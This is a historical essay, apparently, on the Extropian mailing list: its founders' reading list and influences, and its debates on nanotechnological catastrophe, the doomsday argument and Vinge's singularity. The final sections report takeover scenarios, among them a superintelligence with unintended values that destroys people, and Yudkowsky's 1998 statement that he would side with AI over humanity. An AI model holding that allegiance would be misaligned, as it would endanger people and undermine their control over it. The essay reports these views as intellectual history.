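Bostrom published the email himself on 9 January 2023 because he had heard that somebody was searching the archive for embarrassing material. He called the email disgusting, said that it did not represent his views "then or now", and apologised without reservation. He wrote that whether genes contribute to differences in ability between groups was outside his field and that he would leave the question to others. Sandberg, by then his colleague at Oxford, shared the statement on Twitter two days later, according to *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's Apology for an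 Old Email*.

Bostrom also wrote that he had apologised within 24 hours. He may have done so, since copies of the archive have gaps, but he was still arguing his case in surviving posts from the following week. On 26 August he replied to a suggestion that he use more precise words, saying he would hate to give up "the most expressive part of my language". On 30 August, in a passage that Forste quotes, he defended the sentence again and asked whether his critic had taken it to mean all black people.

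Yudkowsky had mourned the loss of the list's early posts. But Bostrom's *Apology* says it would probably have been best for everything written on the list to be "buried and forgotten", because others had since taken up the good ideas and explained them better. Oxford University investigated, and on 10 August 2023 it told Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere.

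## Which authors and books did the founders cite?

On 25 July 1996, Max More posted version 2.6 of the *Extropian Principles*, which ended with a reading list of 47 titles. Almost a third are science fiction, and most of the others are popular books about technology, markets or the mind. The oldest non-fiction title dates from the 1960s. The list includes nothing by Friedrich Hayek or Friedrich Nietzsche, although both influenced the *Principles* considerably, so it is not a full record of what More had read.

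### The reading list

More put ten titles first and suggested that a newcomer could learn a lot from these alone:

- Paul Churchland, *Matter and Consciousness*, an introduction to the philosophy of mind by a philosopher who holds that the mind is the brain
- Richard Dawkins, *The Selfish Gene*, on evolution as competition between genes
- Eric Drexler, *Engines of Creation*, on machines that would build things molecule by molecule
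- David Friedman, *The Machinery of Freedom*, a case for replacing the state, including its courts and police, with private firms
- Hans Moravec, *Mind Children*, on uploading and on robots that overtake people
- Ed Regis, *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*, a science writer's tour of cryonics, nanotechnology and similar projects
- Julian Simon, *The Ultimate Resource*, on why people will not run out of raw materials
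- Robert Anton Wilson, *Prometheus Rising*, a manual for reprogramming one's own mind
- Ayn Rand, *Atlas Shrugged*, a novel in which the ablest inventors and industrialists go on strike
- Marc Stiegler, *The Gentle Seduction*, whose title story follows a woman as she accepts one new technology after another

The order is alphabetical, with the fiction last, so it does not show which of the ten mattered most to More. The whole list divides roughly as follows.

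| Kind | Titles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 15 | *Atlas Shrugged*; Robert Heinlein, *Time Enough for Love*; Vernor Vinge, *True Names* |
| Philosophy, evolution and physics | 6 | *The Selfish Gene*; J. L. Mackie, *The Miracle of Theism* |
| Self-help and psychology | 6 | *Prometheus Rising*; Stephen Covey, *The 7 Habits of Highly Effective People* |
| General futurism | 6 | *Great Mambo Chicken*; Freeman Dyson, *Infinite in All Directions* |
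| Cryonics and life extension | 5 | Robert Ettinger, *The Prospect of Immortality*; Alan Harrington, *The Immortalist* |
| Libertarian economics and politics | 5 | *The Machinery of Freedom*; Jan Narveson, *The Libertarian Idea* |
| Nanotechnology and robotics | 4 | *Engines of Creation*; *Mind Children* |

Politics takes up more of the list than the table shows, because much of the fiction is political too. *Atlas Shrugged*, L. Neil Smith's *The Probability Broach*, Vinge's "The Ungoverned", Eric Frank Russell's *The Great Explosion* and James Hogan's *Voyage from Yesteryear* all attack government or imagine people living well with little or none. Counting these five with the economics would double the libertarian share.

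The reading list may once have had a 48th title, *Up-Wingers*, a second book by F. M. Esfandiary. The archived copy has lost some short lines, and *Up-Wingers* was on a line of its own in the draft that More (1997) included in *Extropian Principles reading list*, when he asked the mailing list for help with an update.

More warned that listing a book did not imply full agreement between its author and the *Principles*. He had picked books that expressed Extropian ideas, but the ideas did not necessarily come from those books. Drexler's *Nanosystems* and Greg Egan's *Quarantine* can't have been sources for the first *Principles*, because they came out in 1992, two years after More printed it. They are also among the newest books on the list, which More had hardly changed since version 2.5 appeared in issue 11 of the magazine. The 1996 list therefore mostly shows what he recommended in about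 1993.

He had probably read most of the 47 books by 1997, when he promised in a message not to include any book in the final version that he had not read. His draft kept 45 of them, but we can't tell from this when he read them. He also did not choose the books entirely on his own, since he thanked several people for comments on drafts of the *Principles* and in 1997 asked everyone on the mailing list for suggestions.

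That request also shows that he thought the reading list still needed a good book on artificial intelligence and one on space travel. Yudkowsky, who had just turned 18, argued for Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* because he considered AI as much a pillar of Extropy as space travel or libertarianism. More had worked through the book at the same age but thought Hofstadter's *The Mind's I* might be easier for beginners. Yudkowsky also wanted more Egan, and praised *Quarantine* as a technical study of why nobody can control humans or superhuman "Powers" simply by giving them goals.

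### Resources, prices and spontaneous order

The *Principles* grew out of an "Extropian Declaration" that More and Tom Bell published in issue 5. By version 2.5 there were five principles: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. More had arranged their initials to spell BEST DO IT SO. Apart from quoting Dyson, he hardly mentions his sources in the text, so readers have to infer them from his other writings, the magazine and unusual wording.

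Boundless expansion means seeking more intelligence, an unlimited lifespan and a place in the universe beyond the Earth. More thinks a shortage of materials on Earth need not stop this expansion, for the same reason that the economist Julian Simon gave in *The Ultimate Resource*. When copper becomes scarce, its price rises, so users waste less of it, miners look for new deposits, and inventors look for substitutes. Simon thought that people usually ended up better supplied than before the shortage, and he called human ingenuity the ultimate resource. More summarizes the argument in one sentence, saying that prices encourage "conservation, substitution, and innovation" and so remove any need to limit growth.

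According to Reboil, issue 9 of the magazine had a joint review of Simon's books called "Economist Against the Apocalyptics", and Simon wrote for issues 11 and 16. The *Principles* also oppose "apocalyptic environmentalism" and its "irresponsible doomsday predictions". This attitude made it harder for the Extropians to accept warnings about technology.

A spontaneous order is one that arises from many people's separate choices without anyone planning it, as a language does. The idea is older than Hayek, but he made it central to the modern case for free markets. If a mine closes and tin becomes scarcer, the price rises, and thousands of manufacturers who have never heard of the mine start using less tin. A central planner would have to find out what each of them needed and what each could use instead, and much of that knowledge is never written down. More writes that price signals "embody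 more information than any person or organization could ever gather".

He does not name Hayek in the *Principles*, but for more on spontaneous order he refers readers to issue 7, which contains his essay "Order Without Orderers". In issue 15 he wrote about Hayek's *Denationalisation of Money*, which proposes that private banks issue competing currencies. The same issue included an introduction to digital cash, which offered a way to try Hayek's proposal with software.

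More also applied the idea well outside economics, to evolution, ecosystems, brains and "agoric open systems", which allocate computer time by letting programs buy and sell it. The phrase comes from work by Drexler and the programmer Mark Miller. The contributor notes to *The Transhumanist Reader* (More and Vita-More, 2013) date Miller and Drexler's "Agoric Papers" to 1988. This attribution is much safer than most because the phrase is rare and *Extropy* interviewed Miller at length in issues 10 and 11.

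Friedman and Rand disagreed about how much government a free society needs. Friedman wanted private firms to sell even law and policing, as Bell proposed in his essay on privately produced law. Rand wanted a state limited to police, courts and an army. In a message of November 1997 that Tony Hollick quotes, More observed that supporters of a minimal state "like Rand" tried to pay for it without taxes, through user fees or lotteries.

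Rand's influence on the *Principles* is harder to prove. More describes Extropians as "rational individualists, living by their own judgment", which would fit the heroes of *Atlas Shrugged*, but plenty of other libertarians wrote the same way. In issue 10 Mark Plus reviewed two books about Rand under the title "Beyond the Poor Man's Extropianism". Judging by the title, he thought her philosophy a lesser version of his own. The founders were in touch with her former circle early on. Issue 2 opens with a letter from the philosopher John Hospers, a former friend of Rand's and the Libertarian Party's first presidential candidate.

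More denied that any of this made Extropianism a libertarian doctrine. In November 1997 he told Bostrom that the *Principles* had never included libertarianism as a defining idea, only shared attitudes and values. He was using the word strictly, for views that allow no taxation. In the ordinary sense, version 2.6 is plainly libertarian. It treats the free market as the embodiment of spontaneous order and lists democracy with feudalism and authoritarianism as things people are "evolving away from". Ben Goertzel, quoted in *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, thought that the fusion of technological optimism with libertarian politics was what made the movement unique. Version 3.0, which More published in 1998, replaced "Spontaneous Order" with "Open Society", a phrase best known from the philosopher Karl Popper.

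### Nietzsche and the essay of 1990

Self-transformation means continual moral, intellectual and physical improvement, and More's methods range from meditation to connecting the brain to a computer. More (2010) wrote in *The Overhuman in the Transhuman* that Nietzsche had directly influenced his essay "Transhumanism: Towards a Futurist Philosophy" and the *Principles*. As a source for self-transformation, he pointed to a passage in *Thus Spoke Zarathustra* where life describes itself as "that which must always overcome itself".

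More was writing twenty years later, in an argument with Bostrom. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Bostrom (2005) saw only surface similarities between transhumanism and Nietzsche. He thought transhumanism had at least as much in common with the English liberal John Stuart Mill, because transhumanists cared about individual liberty and everyone's welfare. More replied that transhumanism could draw on either thinker. A follower of Mill would see helping other people to improve as a duty, while a follower of Nietzsche might do it out of an overflow of strength.

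The 1990 essay supports More's account of his own influences. In it, he defined transhumanism as a class of philosophies of life that seek "the continuation and acceleration of the evolution of intelligent life" (quoted in More 2013, *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*). He wrote that religious believers had no answer to Zarathustra's question about man, "What have you done to overcome him?" He also agreed with Nietzsche that nihilism, the belief that nothing has any value, was only a stage people go through when a mistaken picture of the world breaks down, and he thought they now had the means to leave it behind and affirm values that would keep changing.

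This is strong evidence, but More's 2010 bibliography dates the essay "1990, revised 1996", so only the printed pages of issue 6 can prove that Nietzsche was in the original version. According to a later retelling, Philosophy for Life's *How did transhumanism become the religion of the super-rich?*, the first issue asked readers whether they wanted to be an "ubermensch". That would date the first reference to Nietzsche to 1988, but it also needs checking against the scan.

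More took only the ideas he could use from Nietzsche. He rejected eternal recurrence, the idea that all events repeat forever in the same way. He thought it bizarre as metaphysics, and it leaves no room for progress.

An Extropian essay on the website Telepolis, *From Human to Posthuman*, opens with the words of Nietzsche's Zarathustra on overcoming man, then describes evolution from mindless matter through simple reflexes to conscious thought. Version 2.6 of the *Principles* has almost the same account of evolution but doesn't mention Zarathustra. Nothing in the *Principles* or their reading list proves that More had read Nietzsche.

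The same is true of W. W. Bartley, a philosopher who had studied with Popper. Bartley's *The Retreat to Commitment* addresses an old problem for people who say they believe only what reason supports. If they can't give a reason for trusting reason, a religious believer can reply that everyone starts from faith. Bartley proposed that rationalists stop asking for a foundation and hold any belief, including the belief in criticism, only as long as it stays open to criticism. He called this pancritical rationalism. More gave a talk about it at the first Extro conference in 1994, beginning with Nietzsche's remark that it takes courage to attack one's own convictions. Yet Bartley's book is not on the January 1996 list, and More added it to the October 1997 draft.

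The 1996 list omits at least three authors whom More had used by then, and it includes no older forerunners of any nationality. The absence of the Russian cosmists is therefore weak evidence about what he had read.

### Optimism, freezing and robots

More set out the third principle at length in "Dynamic Optimism", in issue 8. In the *Principles* he distinguishes dynamic optimists, who expect to do the work themselves, from people with faith in the future, who expect God, the state or visitors from space to solve their problems. He mocks passive hope as the optimism of Pollyanna and Dr Pangloss. He also plays on "future shock", the futurist Alvin Toffler's name for the distress that too much change brings. In one passage he writes that Extropians change too fast to feel it, but in another that they delight in it.

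The closest author on the reading list is FM-2030, who was born Fereidoun M. Esfandiary. The list includes *Optimism One* under his old name and *Are You a Transhuman?* under his new one. His *Up-Wingers* proposed an "up" wing in politics to replace left and right. More may have been thinking of it when he ended his section on optimism with "Forward! Upward! Outward!", but the resemblance is only in the wording.

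The case is better for the word "transhuman". *Are You a Transhuman?* contains questionnaires that let readers measure how far their habits and attitudes had moved away from tradition. By that measure, a person in 1989 could be well on the way to being transhuman without any new technology in the body. More used the word in much the same way. He wrote that people become transhuman when they have "fully integrated these values" into their lives, and posthuman only later, when technology lets them rebuild themselves. Mark Potts reviewed the book in issue 4, so the founders knew of it before the first *Principles* appeared. Issue 15 carried a profile of FM-2030 and some of his forecasts.

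More drew on three authors with complementary proposals about death. One was Robert Ettinger, a physics teacher who made the case for cryonics in *The Prospect of Immortality* (1964). He argued that future doctors might be able to cure both the original disease and the damage from freezing, while a person in a grave has no such chance. In the *Principles*, More calls "biostasis", which includes cryonics, an interim measure, and Ettinger saw cryonics the same way.

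Ettinger could only guess at how the repairs would work. Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) proposed using machines small enough to enter a frozen cell and put its molecules back in order. Drexler also uses the word "biostasis" in that book, though others interested in cryonics were using it by 1996. More's column in issue 2 shows that he had taken up nanotechnology well before the first *Principles*.

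Moravec suggested leaving the body. In *Mind Children* he imagines a robot surgeon that works on a conscious patient's brain one thin layer at a time. It measures a layer, writes a program that behaves the same way, lets the patient switch back and forth to check that nothing feels different, and then removes the tissue. By the end the skull is empty and the patient is running on a computer. More listed the "migration of personality from biological bodies into superior embodiments" among the long-term ways of conquering death. He also expected people to merge with "the products of our minds", a phrase close to Moravec's title. More reviewed the book in issue 2, so this is one of the few cases where a dated document shows that he read an author before writing his own doctrine.

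### The books in the magazine

Signed reviews are better evidence than a reading list, because they show who read a book and roughly when. Nine of the 47 titles had a review of their own in *Extropy*, and Simon's books shared another. Max More reviewed three of the nine: *Mind Children*, Churchland's *A Neurocomputational Perspective* in issue 6, and Charles Platt's novel *The Silicon Man* in issue 8. Other contributors reviewed *The Machinery of Freedom*, *Great Mambo Chicken* and *Nanosystems*. Their reviews are weaker evidence of what More read, since as editor he had presumably read the review but not necessarily the book.

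Issues 5 and 6 also had pages called "Extropian Resources", the first by More and Bell and the second by More and others. Reboil's index gives only the title, but the pages date from about 1990, the same period as the first *Principles*. A book listed there is more likely to have influenced the founders than one first cited in 1996.

The magazine reviewed some books before More added them to the list. His 1997 additions included Dawkins's *The Blind Watchmaker*, Stuart Kauffman's *The Origins of Order* and Regis's *Nano*, all of which the magazine had already reviewed. Other reviewed books were never added. In issue 14, More printed Michael Price's review of *The Physics of Immortality*, in which the physicist Frank Tipler argued that computers near the end of a collapsing universe could bring back everyone who had ever lived. More left the book off the list both in 1996 and in the 1997 draft.

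In a version of McClellan's profile printed in the Ottawa Citizen (1995), More said that everything he published in the magazine had to seem to him "within the bounds of scientific possibility", and complained that people failed to distinguish between different kinds of far-out idea. His rule allowed speculation about uploading or wormholes, as long as the writer could make a case from science.

He could invite most of the authors he admired to write for him, and Simon, Drexler, Moravec and FM-2030 all contributed to *Extropy*. The magazine later became a source itself. At least seven of the 42 chapters in *The Transhumanist Reader*, subtitled "Classical and Contemporary Essays", match pieces in the magazine's index, including Hanson on idea futures, Moravec's "Pigs in Cyberspace" and Ralph Merkle on uploading.

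### Reilly Jones's history

The first known attempt by an Extropian to write the history of these ideas is Reilly Jones's talk "A History of Extropic Thought: Parallel Conceptual Development of Technicism and Humanism", given at Extro 2 in June 1995. Jones regularly wrote reviews for the magazine and had written about Kauffman and the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman. More (1997), in *History of transhumanism*, recommended the written version of the talk to the list on 31 October 1997, when members were discussing how to tell the movement's history. He described it as a substantial article, rich in content, that traced the roots of extropic thinking from ancient times to the present.

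More wanted to put the article on the institute's website. It was then available only in the conference *Proceedings*, which had just been published, more than two years late, at $30 a copy. No free copy seems to be online today, and the names in the article still need to be identified from the printed volume.

Jones's history would be worth finding, because the omission of Fedorov and Tsiolkovsky would matter most in an insider's account. If Jones names them, at least one active Extropian knew about cosmism by the mid-1990s, and so did anyone who listened to the talk or bought the book.

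Later genealogies of transhumanism don't reliably show which authors the founders drew on. The institute's *TRANSHUMANIST FAQ* names FM-2030, Ettinger, Julian Huxley, the psychologist Abraham Maslow and the writer Damien Broderick, and Bostrom's 2005 history goes back to prehistoric burials. Both include people whom the founders may have discovered only afterwards. More, for example, says that he introduced the word "transhumanism" himself and found out only later that Huxley had used it before him.

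## What did people on the list say about human extinction?

People on the list wrote about three technologies that might kill everyone: self-replicating machines, engineered diseases and superhuman AI. They also argued for weeks over the doomsday argument, which is probabilistic reasoning that seems to show humanity will probably die out soon, whatever the cause. Yudkowsky, who later became known for warning about superhuman AI, spent his first years on the list urging people to build it as fast as possible, even after he accepted that it might kill them.

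### How often the subject came up

Judging by its contents list, *Extropy* published little about catastrophe. Of the about 175 items in Reboil's index, around 25 are about politics, law, money or markets, and about ten are about death, cryonics or living longer. The only title that clearly concerns defence against a dangerous technology is the forum on "Nanarchy" in issue 12, though an article on nanotechnology may well discuss its dangers without mentioning them in the title.

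Members returned to the subject more often, usually in bursts. They discussed nanotechnological weapons in August and September 1997, the doomsday argument in August 1998 and the singularity that September. They argued about whether AI would spare people in early 1999 and again in September 2000, and about runaway nanomachines in early 2001. At the archive's average of 45 messages a day, they posted about 82,000 messages in the five years from July 1996. If each of these six bursts ran to 300 messages, which is a guess, they made up about 2 per cent of the total. Even if the bursts were twice that long, more than nine in ten messages were about something else.

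In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, lukeprog (2012) credits the list with hundreds of discussions in which members proposed important ideas that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others later developed in public. But his timeline of ideas about dangerous AI stops at 1993, so he doesn't say which ideas he means.

### Self-replicating machines and engineered disease

The fear of self-replicating machines came from Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, which proposed molecular machines that could build copies of themselves. Drexler warned that artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days" (quoted in Freitas 2000, *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*). This scenario is usually called grey goo. It would happen so fast because the machines would keep doubling in number. Suppose a machine weighs a trillionth of a gram, about as much as a bacterium, and that it and all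 its descendants copy themselves every hour. After about 100 doublings, or a little over four days, the machines would outweigh all life on Earth.

Grey goo was an awkward problem for people who wanted little or no government, because courts and private police mostly act after a crime, and grey goo would leave nobody alive to act. One proposed answer was nanarchy, or policing by tiny robots. The magazine's 1994 forum, subtitled "Automated police & defense systems", had contributions from Hanson, Finney, Szabo, Drexler and Dinkelacker. The forum is good evidence that the magazine took the problem seriously by 1994, but Reboil doesn't list the contributors' positions, so it is unclear which of them thought such machines would work.

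The question came back on the list in August 1997. On 20 August, Bostrom quoted Sandberg as saying that in a world with nanotechnology he would invest in several "active shields", meaning defensive nanomachines, and make them slightly different from everybody else's. A weapon that got through one kind of shield might then fail against another. Bostrom asked whether anyone had studied whether shields could work. Sandberg answered the next day that immune systems do fairly well against natural "goo", though they use a lot of energy, so he thought shields were feasible but unlikely to be perfect. The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because germs evolve by trial and error, whereas someone designing a weapon could study the shield first.

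Finney and Bostrom disagreed about what would happen once somebody had nanotechnology. Finney predicted a band of "war zones". Bostrom thought this assumed that the first "nanopower" would fail to take over the world, an assumption he found very dubious. Carl Feynman (1997), in *Goo prophylaxis*, disputed the sudden leap in technology that such a takeover required. He agreed that if somebody went quickly from the technology of 1997 to machines made of diamond-like material, an army fighting them would be like a bear fighting a helicopter gunship. But he expected a series of weaker materials first. In his next post, he said that each stage would need thousands of years of work by good scientists and engineers, too much for any group to do alone and in secret. By the time anyone had diamond-like weapons, the rest of the world would have years of experience fighting with weaker ones.

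The two men disagreed mainly about how far ahead the leader would be. If Feynman was right, other countries could watch, copy and prepare. But if one group could do in a month what took the others ten years, Bostrom's prediction looks much more plausible. Neither could settle the question, because nobody knew how hard the intermediate stages would be.

Bostrom was not much interested in accidents, since he thought designers could make replicators that couldn't mutate. He worried about people who would release destructive machines on purpose, and on 1 September he called these weapons "black goo" to distinguish them from the accidental grey kind. He added that replicators would give their owner an immense military advantage even if they couldn't survive outdoors, because the owner could grow unlimited weapons in large tanks at almost no cost. He told the others that he planned to draw on the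 thread for a paper about nanotechnology and strategy. By the following February, Porter (1998) was collecting links on the subject in *Active shields / grey goo URLs*, including one to a page of Bostrom's on nanotechnology.

Another member, Dan Clemmensen, thought the only way to avoid extinction was to bring about the singularity before anyone learned to design "evil goo". Bostrom called this an interesting proposal, but objected to Clemmensen's definition of the singularity as the point past which prediction becomes meaningless. Bostrom had heard Drexler warn at Extro 3 against using the idea as an excuse to stop thinking. The definition also creates a more serious problem for the plan, because if nobody can predict anything about the world after the singularity, Clemmensen had no basis for saying it would be safer than a world with goo.

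Engineered disease got much less attention. In the 1997 discussion Sandberg said only that, in a world with plenty of biotechnology, he would make sure he knew people with good medical knowledge. In early 2001 a contributor to *Gray Goo discussion* argued that enhanced biotechnology was a bigger risk than grey goo, with or without nanomachines, because "Bio already has the replication trick down." This was a strong point, since members had spent weeks debating whether anyone could build a replicator that would survive in the wild, and viruses and bacteria already do. The list's *Extropians By Subject* index for about August 2000 includes a thread called ">H Ebola", but the title doesn't show whether the thread discussed weapons or human extinction.

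### The doomsday argument

The doomsday argument does not depend on any particular threat, such as grey goo or germs. Bostrom (1997) raised it again on 13 July in *The Doomsday argument*, about half a year after the list had discussed it briefly and inconclusively. He credited the astrophysicist Brandon Carter with the idea and the philosopher John Leslie with much of its development. He thought it mattered especially to this audience because it was "a potential refutation of the core of the transhumanist world-view". Transhumanists expected a vast future population, and the argument seems to show that there won't be one.

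Bostrom began with two urns, one holding ten balls numbered 1 to 10 and the other holding a million balls numbered 1 to 1,000,000. You don't know which is which. You draw ball number 7 from the left urn. The chance of drawing that ball is one in ten if the urn holds ten balls and one in a million if it holds a million. If you first thought the left urn was equally likely to be either one, you should now be about 99.999 per cent sure that it holds ten balls.

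Now replace the balls with people, numbered in order of birth. Roughly 60 billion people had been born by the 1990s, on the figure Bostrom used. Suppose for simplicity that there are only two possible futures. In the short one 100 billion people are ever born, and in the long one 10 trillion. Suppose also that, after thinking about wars, asteroids and so on, you give the short future a probability of 10 per cent. Then you take into account that you are about the 60-billionth person:

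1. If the future is short, the chance that a randomly chosen person has exactly your number is 1 in 100 billion.
2. If the future is long, that chance is 1 in 10 trillion, which is a hundred times smaller.
3. Your number therefore counts a hundred to one in favour of the short future.
4. The odds on the short future were 1 to 9. They become 100 to 9, a probability of about 92 per cent.

The calculation assumes that you can treat yourself as a random draw from everyone who will ever live, and most of the argument on the list was about whether that assumption is justified. The calculation is the same however people die.

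Bostrom mostly defended the doomsday argument against objections he thought too quick, without committing himself to its conclusion. In August 1998 Finney suggested that he and his contemporaries were special because they were the first people to know about the argument. Every species that discovers it must have such a generation, he argued, and that generation can learn nothing from it about how long the species has left. Bostrom replied that Finney was in effect changing the "reference class", the group you treat yourself as a random draw from. If that group is everyone who knows the argument, the conclusion is that few people will know it in future. This could be because humans have died out, or because they are numerous but have forgotten it.

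Finney also disliked any version in which he might have been born at another time, since he doubted that a person born thousands of years later could still be him. Bostrom asked whether Finney knew the exact second of his birth. If he could be unsure of the second, he could be unsure of the minute, and some old people don't know the year. Bostrom saw no clear point at which this uncertainty had to stop.

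One of Hanson's two objections was that even if the argument was valid, it would predict "change" and not necessarily "doom", because creatures like us might disappear by turning into something else. Bostrom suspected this reading was viable, though it again depended on the reference class. But he warned that it was poor comfort for people who hoped to live on into the posthuman world themselves, and many on the list had signed up for cryonics.

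Hanson also made a more fundamental objection, to Bostrom's defence of the doomsday argument. Bostrom had imagined people with amnesia who don't know when in history they live and then find out. In *Critiquing the Doomsday Argument* and, three days later, *Doomsday Closing Argument*, Hanson (1998) accepted that such people should become more pessimistic when they learn that they were born early, but he thought they should have been unusually optimistic before they learned it.

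Hanson's example was a musician who wakes up hung over in a hotel room and can't remember who he is. Only 25 per cent of musicians have lasting careers, but those who do spend three times as many nights in hotels. Out of every hundred musicians, the 25 with lasting careers therefore fill as many rooms as the other 75, so the man should put his chance of a lasting career at 50 per cent. In the same way, somebody who knows only that he is a human being should favour the future that contains more human beings. In the example above, that makes the long future a hundred times more likely relative to the short one, so the odds on the short future fall from 1:9 to 1:900. Learning that he is the 60-billionth person multiplies those odds by a hundred, which brings them back to 1:9, the 10 per cent chance he started with. "After all, I don't have amnesia," Hanson added.

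The arithmetic is right, so the dispute is about the principle that Hanson needed before he could apply it, the "Self-Indication axiom". Bostrom's *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument* treats this principle as one of the chief hidden assumptions to examine. Anyone who accepts it must favour theories on which more people exist, even when no other evidence supports them, and many philosophers find that as hard to believe as the doomsday argument. Hanson stopped there because the conversation had gone on long enough, and neither man was persuaded.

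### The 1998 debate on Vinge's singularity

A week later the list turned to Vinge. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* lists the 34 people Hanson had invited to comment on Vinge's writings. Thirteen did, including More, Bostrom, Sandberg and Yudkowsky. Those who did not included Drexler, Minsky, Moravec and the statistician I. J. Good, who had written about an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Vinge answered the comments, and from 6 to 20 September anyone could join the discussion on the list.

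Vinge had predicted in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He thought the post-human era might begin within a month or two of the first superhuman intelligence, or even a day or two. Hanson quotes him as saying there was "an opaque wall across the future", beyond which "things are completely unknowable". His claims about speed and predictability were separate, and people could accept one without the other.

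Hanson attacked both. His comment in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* starts with an engineer that redesigns itself to be 1 per cent smarter, then uses the extra intelligence to do it again slightly faster. If the first step takes a month and every later step is equally hard, infinitely many steps take only 101 months, and intelligence becomes infinite. Hanson argued that the steps would get harder, because people make the easiest improvements first. If each step is 1 per cent harder than the last, every step takes a month, and intelligence grows steadily instead of exploding. He pointed out that average IQ scores had risen throughout the century without accelerating, and that computers had made engineers more capable without speeding up progress in computing, because the design tasks got harder too.

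In *Singularity*, posted to the list, Hanson (1998) treated the dispute as one about timing. He wrote that most thoughtful people would admit that our descendants might be unimaginable in a billion years, but that Vinge expected this within a few years of the first superhuman AI. Finney replied that computers might have been too weak so far to affect the rate of progress, and that they would matter much more once their total power exceeded that of all human brains. Hanson answered that this might give a doubling time of two years, but he was not sure that was fast enough for Vinge.

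Max More also predicted a slower change, "a Surge, not a Singularity", for more practical reasons. He had no doubt that people would one day build AI with human-level intelligence, but saw no reason why it would quickly make itself much smarter. Humans already have human-level intelligence, he argued, and their cognitive scientists had not found a way to make them much smarter. He added that even a true superintelligence would have to run experiments, raise money and work with slower people and companies.

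More's argument is weakest where he compares one fast AI with a community of human researchers, who can divide the work. People could copy an AI as well as speed it up, so there would soon be a community of AIs too. He partly allowed for this, writing that millions of fast minds working together would bring impressively swift improvements, but still not a sudden break.

Almost everyone rejected the idea of an opaque wall. Hanson expected a fog, in which the view fades gradually. He wrote that goldfish can't understand us because they can't think abstractly at all, whereas people can, and could probably follow an explanation of a mind much more capable than their own. Finney compared people to insects, which don't understand us. But butterflies successfully treat us as a possible threat, and lice and cockroaches do well by living close to us. He suggested that people might predict posthumans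 in the same limited way. Even so, such predictions might not protect people from posthumans.

Bostrom had a practical reason for rejecting the idea that the world after the singularity was unpredictable. If nobody could know anything about that world, there would be no point in trying to make it turn out well. He thought people could predict a good deal. A superintelligence would spread through space in all directions at a large fraction of the speed of light and arrange matter to produce as much as possible of whatever it valued. Predicting the future would therefore require knowing the superintelligence's values, which would normally be those of its creators. He called this the track hypothesis, because each possible set of values would lead history along its own track to a different end.

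This led Bostrom to explain how the creators of such a machine could, through a serious mistake, give it values they did not intend. In his view, the machine would not notice the error and choose a worthier goal, because the tendency to rebel is at most a feature of human psychology. He saw nothing implausible about a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible, except that it was hard to imagine why anyone would build one. Such a machine would also destroy people, since they are made of matter, though he did not mention this.

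Others thought that no single machine was likely to become so powerful. Sandberg discussed "dominant technologies", which would give their first owner practically unlimited power over everyone else. The United States was the first country with nuclear weapons and still could not stop others from developing them. Sandberg also expected AI and nanotechnology to come out of years of research by competing groups, so he thought neither was likely to become dominant. His argument is close to Feynman's about goo. Michael Nielsen, a quantum theorist, doubted that a superhuman machine would even want to dominate people. He wrote that humans and bacteria both have a claim to be the Earth's dominant species because they mostly want different things.

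Hanson's comment hardly touches on danger, and More's only reference is a closing joke that he would treat all computers with respect in case he was wrong. This fits their views on speed, since gradual change, with machines having to trade with people, would leave time to correct mistakes. Vinge took the danger more seriously. In his replies he wrote that his singularity did not rule out the destruction of humanity, and that he hoped for a slow transition because it would be "ever so much safer". The worst case he described was an arms race between two states that each believed the first to build a superhuman mind would win for ever. They would take bigger and bigger risks in the final hours, and he wrote that this "might be a real extinction event".

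Yudkowsky agreed with Vinge about the speed. He began his comment by warning that his first allegiance was to the singularity, not humanity. He didn't know whether superhuman minds would improve people or "disassemble us for spare atoms", but he said he would side with them if it came down to "Us or Them".

### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky took this view because he thought that moral questions probably have true answers, as questions in physics do, and that a superhuman mind would be better at finding them and more likely to act on them. If it killed everyone, he believed, it would have reasons that its victims would accept if they were clever enough. He admitted that he could be "suicidally wrong" if morality was only a product of human evolution. A machine would then have no particular reason to arrive at goals acceptable to people.

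Yudkowsky also thought that giving an AI a fixed goal was "a hideously bad idea", because a machine told to serve humans might come to apply the word "humans" to robots, or "serve" to extermination. This is a real difficulty, and it is close to Bostrom's worry about unintended values. Bostrom thought the creators should avoid this mistake, whereas Yudkowsky wanted them to impose no goals and let the AI reason its way to the right ones.

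In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, posted on 7 September, Yudkowsky (1998) recalls that he used to be sure the "Powers", meaning superhuman minds, would be ethical and would therefore make him one of them. He was still sure they would be ethical, but he now accepted that efficiency alone might require them to kill everybody. "Is it so horrible if humanity dies giving birth to something greater," he asked. He added that his dedication would stay much the same for any probability of the dark outcomes between 0 and 90 per cent. So he had recognised the danger by September 1998, but he did not yet think it was a reason to act differently.

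A member called den Otter objected strongly. He asked whether people could rely on surviving, and Yudkowsky answered that they could not assume a 90 per cent chance but could behave as if they had one. In January 1999 Yudkowsky repeated that if a sane AI turned out to be a threat to humanity, he would side with the AI. He was more worried about an insane one, which might be "randomly destructive".

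By March Yudkowsky was arguing from human survival as well. Den Otter quotes his estimate that humanity had "no more than a 30% chance of making it". Yudkowsky thought 2020 was the most realistic date for a seed AI, a program that starts out simple and improves itself until it is superhuman. He expected a war with nanotechnological weapons before 2015. On these dates the war would come first, so developing AI sooner would improve humanity's odds.

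Den Otter proposed escaping to Mars, and said that a rational person would do almost anything to delay the singularity until he could become a Power himself. On 25 March Yudkowsky called the Mars plan impractical. He argued that if only one person could become a Power, everyone would sabotage everyone else, and den Otter would have at most a one in a hundred chance of winning. He thought den Otter was better off hoping for a benevolent AI, and that the way to get the best odds was to "create an AI Power as fast as possible". He added that an AI might decide to spare people, but nanomachines certainly would not.

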